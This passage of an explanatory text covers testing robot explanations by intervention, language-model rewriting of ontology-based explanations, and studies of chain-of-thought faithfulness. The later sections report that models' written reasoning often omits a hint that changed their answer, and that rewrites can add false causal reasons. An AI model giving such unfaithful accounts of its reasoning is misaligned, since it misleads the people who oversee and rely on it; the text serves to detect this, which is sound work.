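- If the chart had recorded an allergy, the robot would have fetched the substitute.

Both are correct in all eight states, because in the model the chart is always right. To tell them apart, the engineer can run a test, without a real patient, in which the patient is allergic but the chart records no allergy. The robot takes the penicillin, so the first statement is false and the second still holds. The engineer should therefore also test all nine combinations of values that the robot's own variables can have, with three values for the chart and three for the cabinet.

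### Testing an explanation of learned behaviour

Engineers increasingly train robots on examples instead of writing rules for them. A learned policy has no written program to check an explanation against, so the explanation is a hypothesis about what the policy responds to, and it can fit all the past data and still be wrong.

Suppose engineers train a robot on records from a hospital where the day shift keeps the penicillin in the left cabinet and leaves the corridor light on. The night shift moves the penicillin to the right cabinet and switches the light off. The trained robot makes no mistakes there. Two readable rules explain its behaviour with patients who are not allergic:

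| Penicillin | Light | In the records? | "It goes where the penicillin is" | "It goes left when the light is on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | on | yes | left | left |
| right | off | yes | right | right |
| left | off | no | left | right |
| right | on | no | right | left |

Both rules match every past delivery. Another thousand deliveries in the same hospital would not help choose between them, because the rules differ only in the last two rows.

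An *intervention* creates such a case on purpose. The engineer switches the light off during the day, leaves the penicillin on the left and watches where the robot goes. If it goes right, the first rule is false, and the robot will fail in a hospital that turns its lights off during the day to save electricity. If it goes left, the second rule is false. The first rule has passed a test it could have failed, but a third rule might still fit better, for example that the robot goes left before 6 p.m. The engineer has to think of such alternatives and find a case that separates each of them from the favoured rule.

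Passing a few tests doesn't show that a rule is reliable. As with the robot's confidence figures, it takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that a rule fails in less than 1% of cases, and the result applies only to the kinds of case the tests covered.

### Letting a language model choose the words

Explanations that a program assembles from logic are often long and clumsy, so one option is to have a language model rewrite them. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. The system uses an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them, to store what the robot has done.

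In their test, a robot and a person inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. The researchers recorded 18 runs and compared all 153 pairs. For each pair, the system listed the differences in cost, duration and number of tasks. It also recorded whether each run was typical, meaning that all three values fell within the narrowest range covering at least 68% of runs. The researchers then instructed the language model gpt-oss:20b to shorten and simplify the text without changing its meaning. The system produced each comparison at three levels of detail.

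| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Similarity of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 28 | 19 | 0.71 |
| middle | 742 | 105 | 0.87 |
| highest | 1,789 | 132 | 0.79 |

At the highest level, the original would take about 12 minutes to listen to, and the rewrite under a minute. A standard readability score, based on word and sentence length, rose from 48 to 85. However, one of the 153 rewrites at this level was still 941 words long and harder to read than the original. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues advise users to inspect the explanations their own systems produce.

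The rewrites are clearly shorter, but the similarity figure is weak evidence that they are accurate. It compares how often each word occurs in the two texts but ignores word order. "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than plan X" would get a perfect score of 1 because they contain the same words. The measure also leaves out very common words. If these include "not", as they do in the standard English list in the researchers' software library, then "the patient is not allergic" and "the patient is allergic" would count as identical. The study had no human listeners and didn't check the rewrites claim by claim.

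A rewrite can lose information. In the published example, the first rewrite describes plan X as typical and plan Y as atypical. When a user asks for something shorter, the new version still describes plan X as typical but omits that plan Y is atypical. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also let users of the ontology decide what makes one plan better than another, so a listener who hears only that plan X is "better" doesn't learn by what standard.

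A rewrite can also add a reason, which is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital robot's record lists four facts: the chart entry is "not allergic", the cabinet is full, the light is on, and the robot took the penicillin from the left. A language model might turn these into "Because the light was on, the robot could see the penicillin in the left cabinet." The record doesn't link the light to what the robot saw, and the link is false if the camera works in the dark. But the sentence reads well, and every fact in it is in the record.

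To catch this, an engineer can break the rewrite into single claims and look for each one in the derivation. Words such as "because", "so" and "in order to" need their own check, since each expresses a connection between facts. The engineer can also leave irrelevant facts, like the light, out of the language model's input, which makes the model less likely to use them.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

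If the agent is a language model, it can write an explanation without any derivation. The explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that actually led to the answer. Researchers test faithfulness with interventions too.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

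In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without using hints. They asked each model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, then checked whether it systematically gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. GPT-4o-mini did this for 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning for only 0.04%.

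Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on one test and very well on the other. The second test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction. A model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it, so a low rate of contradictions is not enough to show that its stated reasons are the real ones. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the percentages may be out of date, but the same tests work on any model.

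A hospital could apply these tests to a robot controlled by a language model. If the robot explains that it chose penicillin because the chart records no allergy, an engineer can add an allergy to the chart in a simulation and run the case again. If the robot still chooses penicillin, the chart was not the reason, or not the only one. The engineer can also add a note that a senior doctor prefers penicillin. If the note changes the robot's choice but its explanation still mentions only the chart, the explanation is unfaithful.

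### A checklist of failures

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The listener model is wrong. | After the explanation, the listener still expects a different action. |
| The agent's information is out of date. | The listener disagrees about a fact, and a check proves the listener right. |
| A reason is missing. | Changing an unmentioned fact changes the action. |
| A reason is superfluous. | Changing it never changes the action, alone or together with other facts. |
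| The explanation confuses a fact with the evidence for it. | Its predictions fail when the chart is wrong. |
| A rule fits only past behaviour. | It fails when the engineer separates two facts that had always occurred together. |
| Rewording has added a reason. | The text contains a "because" that is not in the derivation. |
| A language model's stated reason is not the real one. | A hint changes the answer, but the stated reasons don't mention it. |
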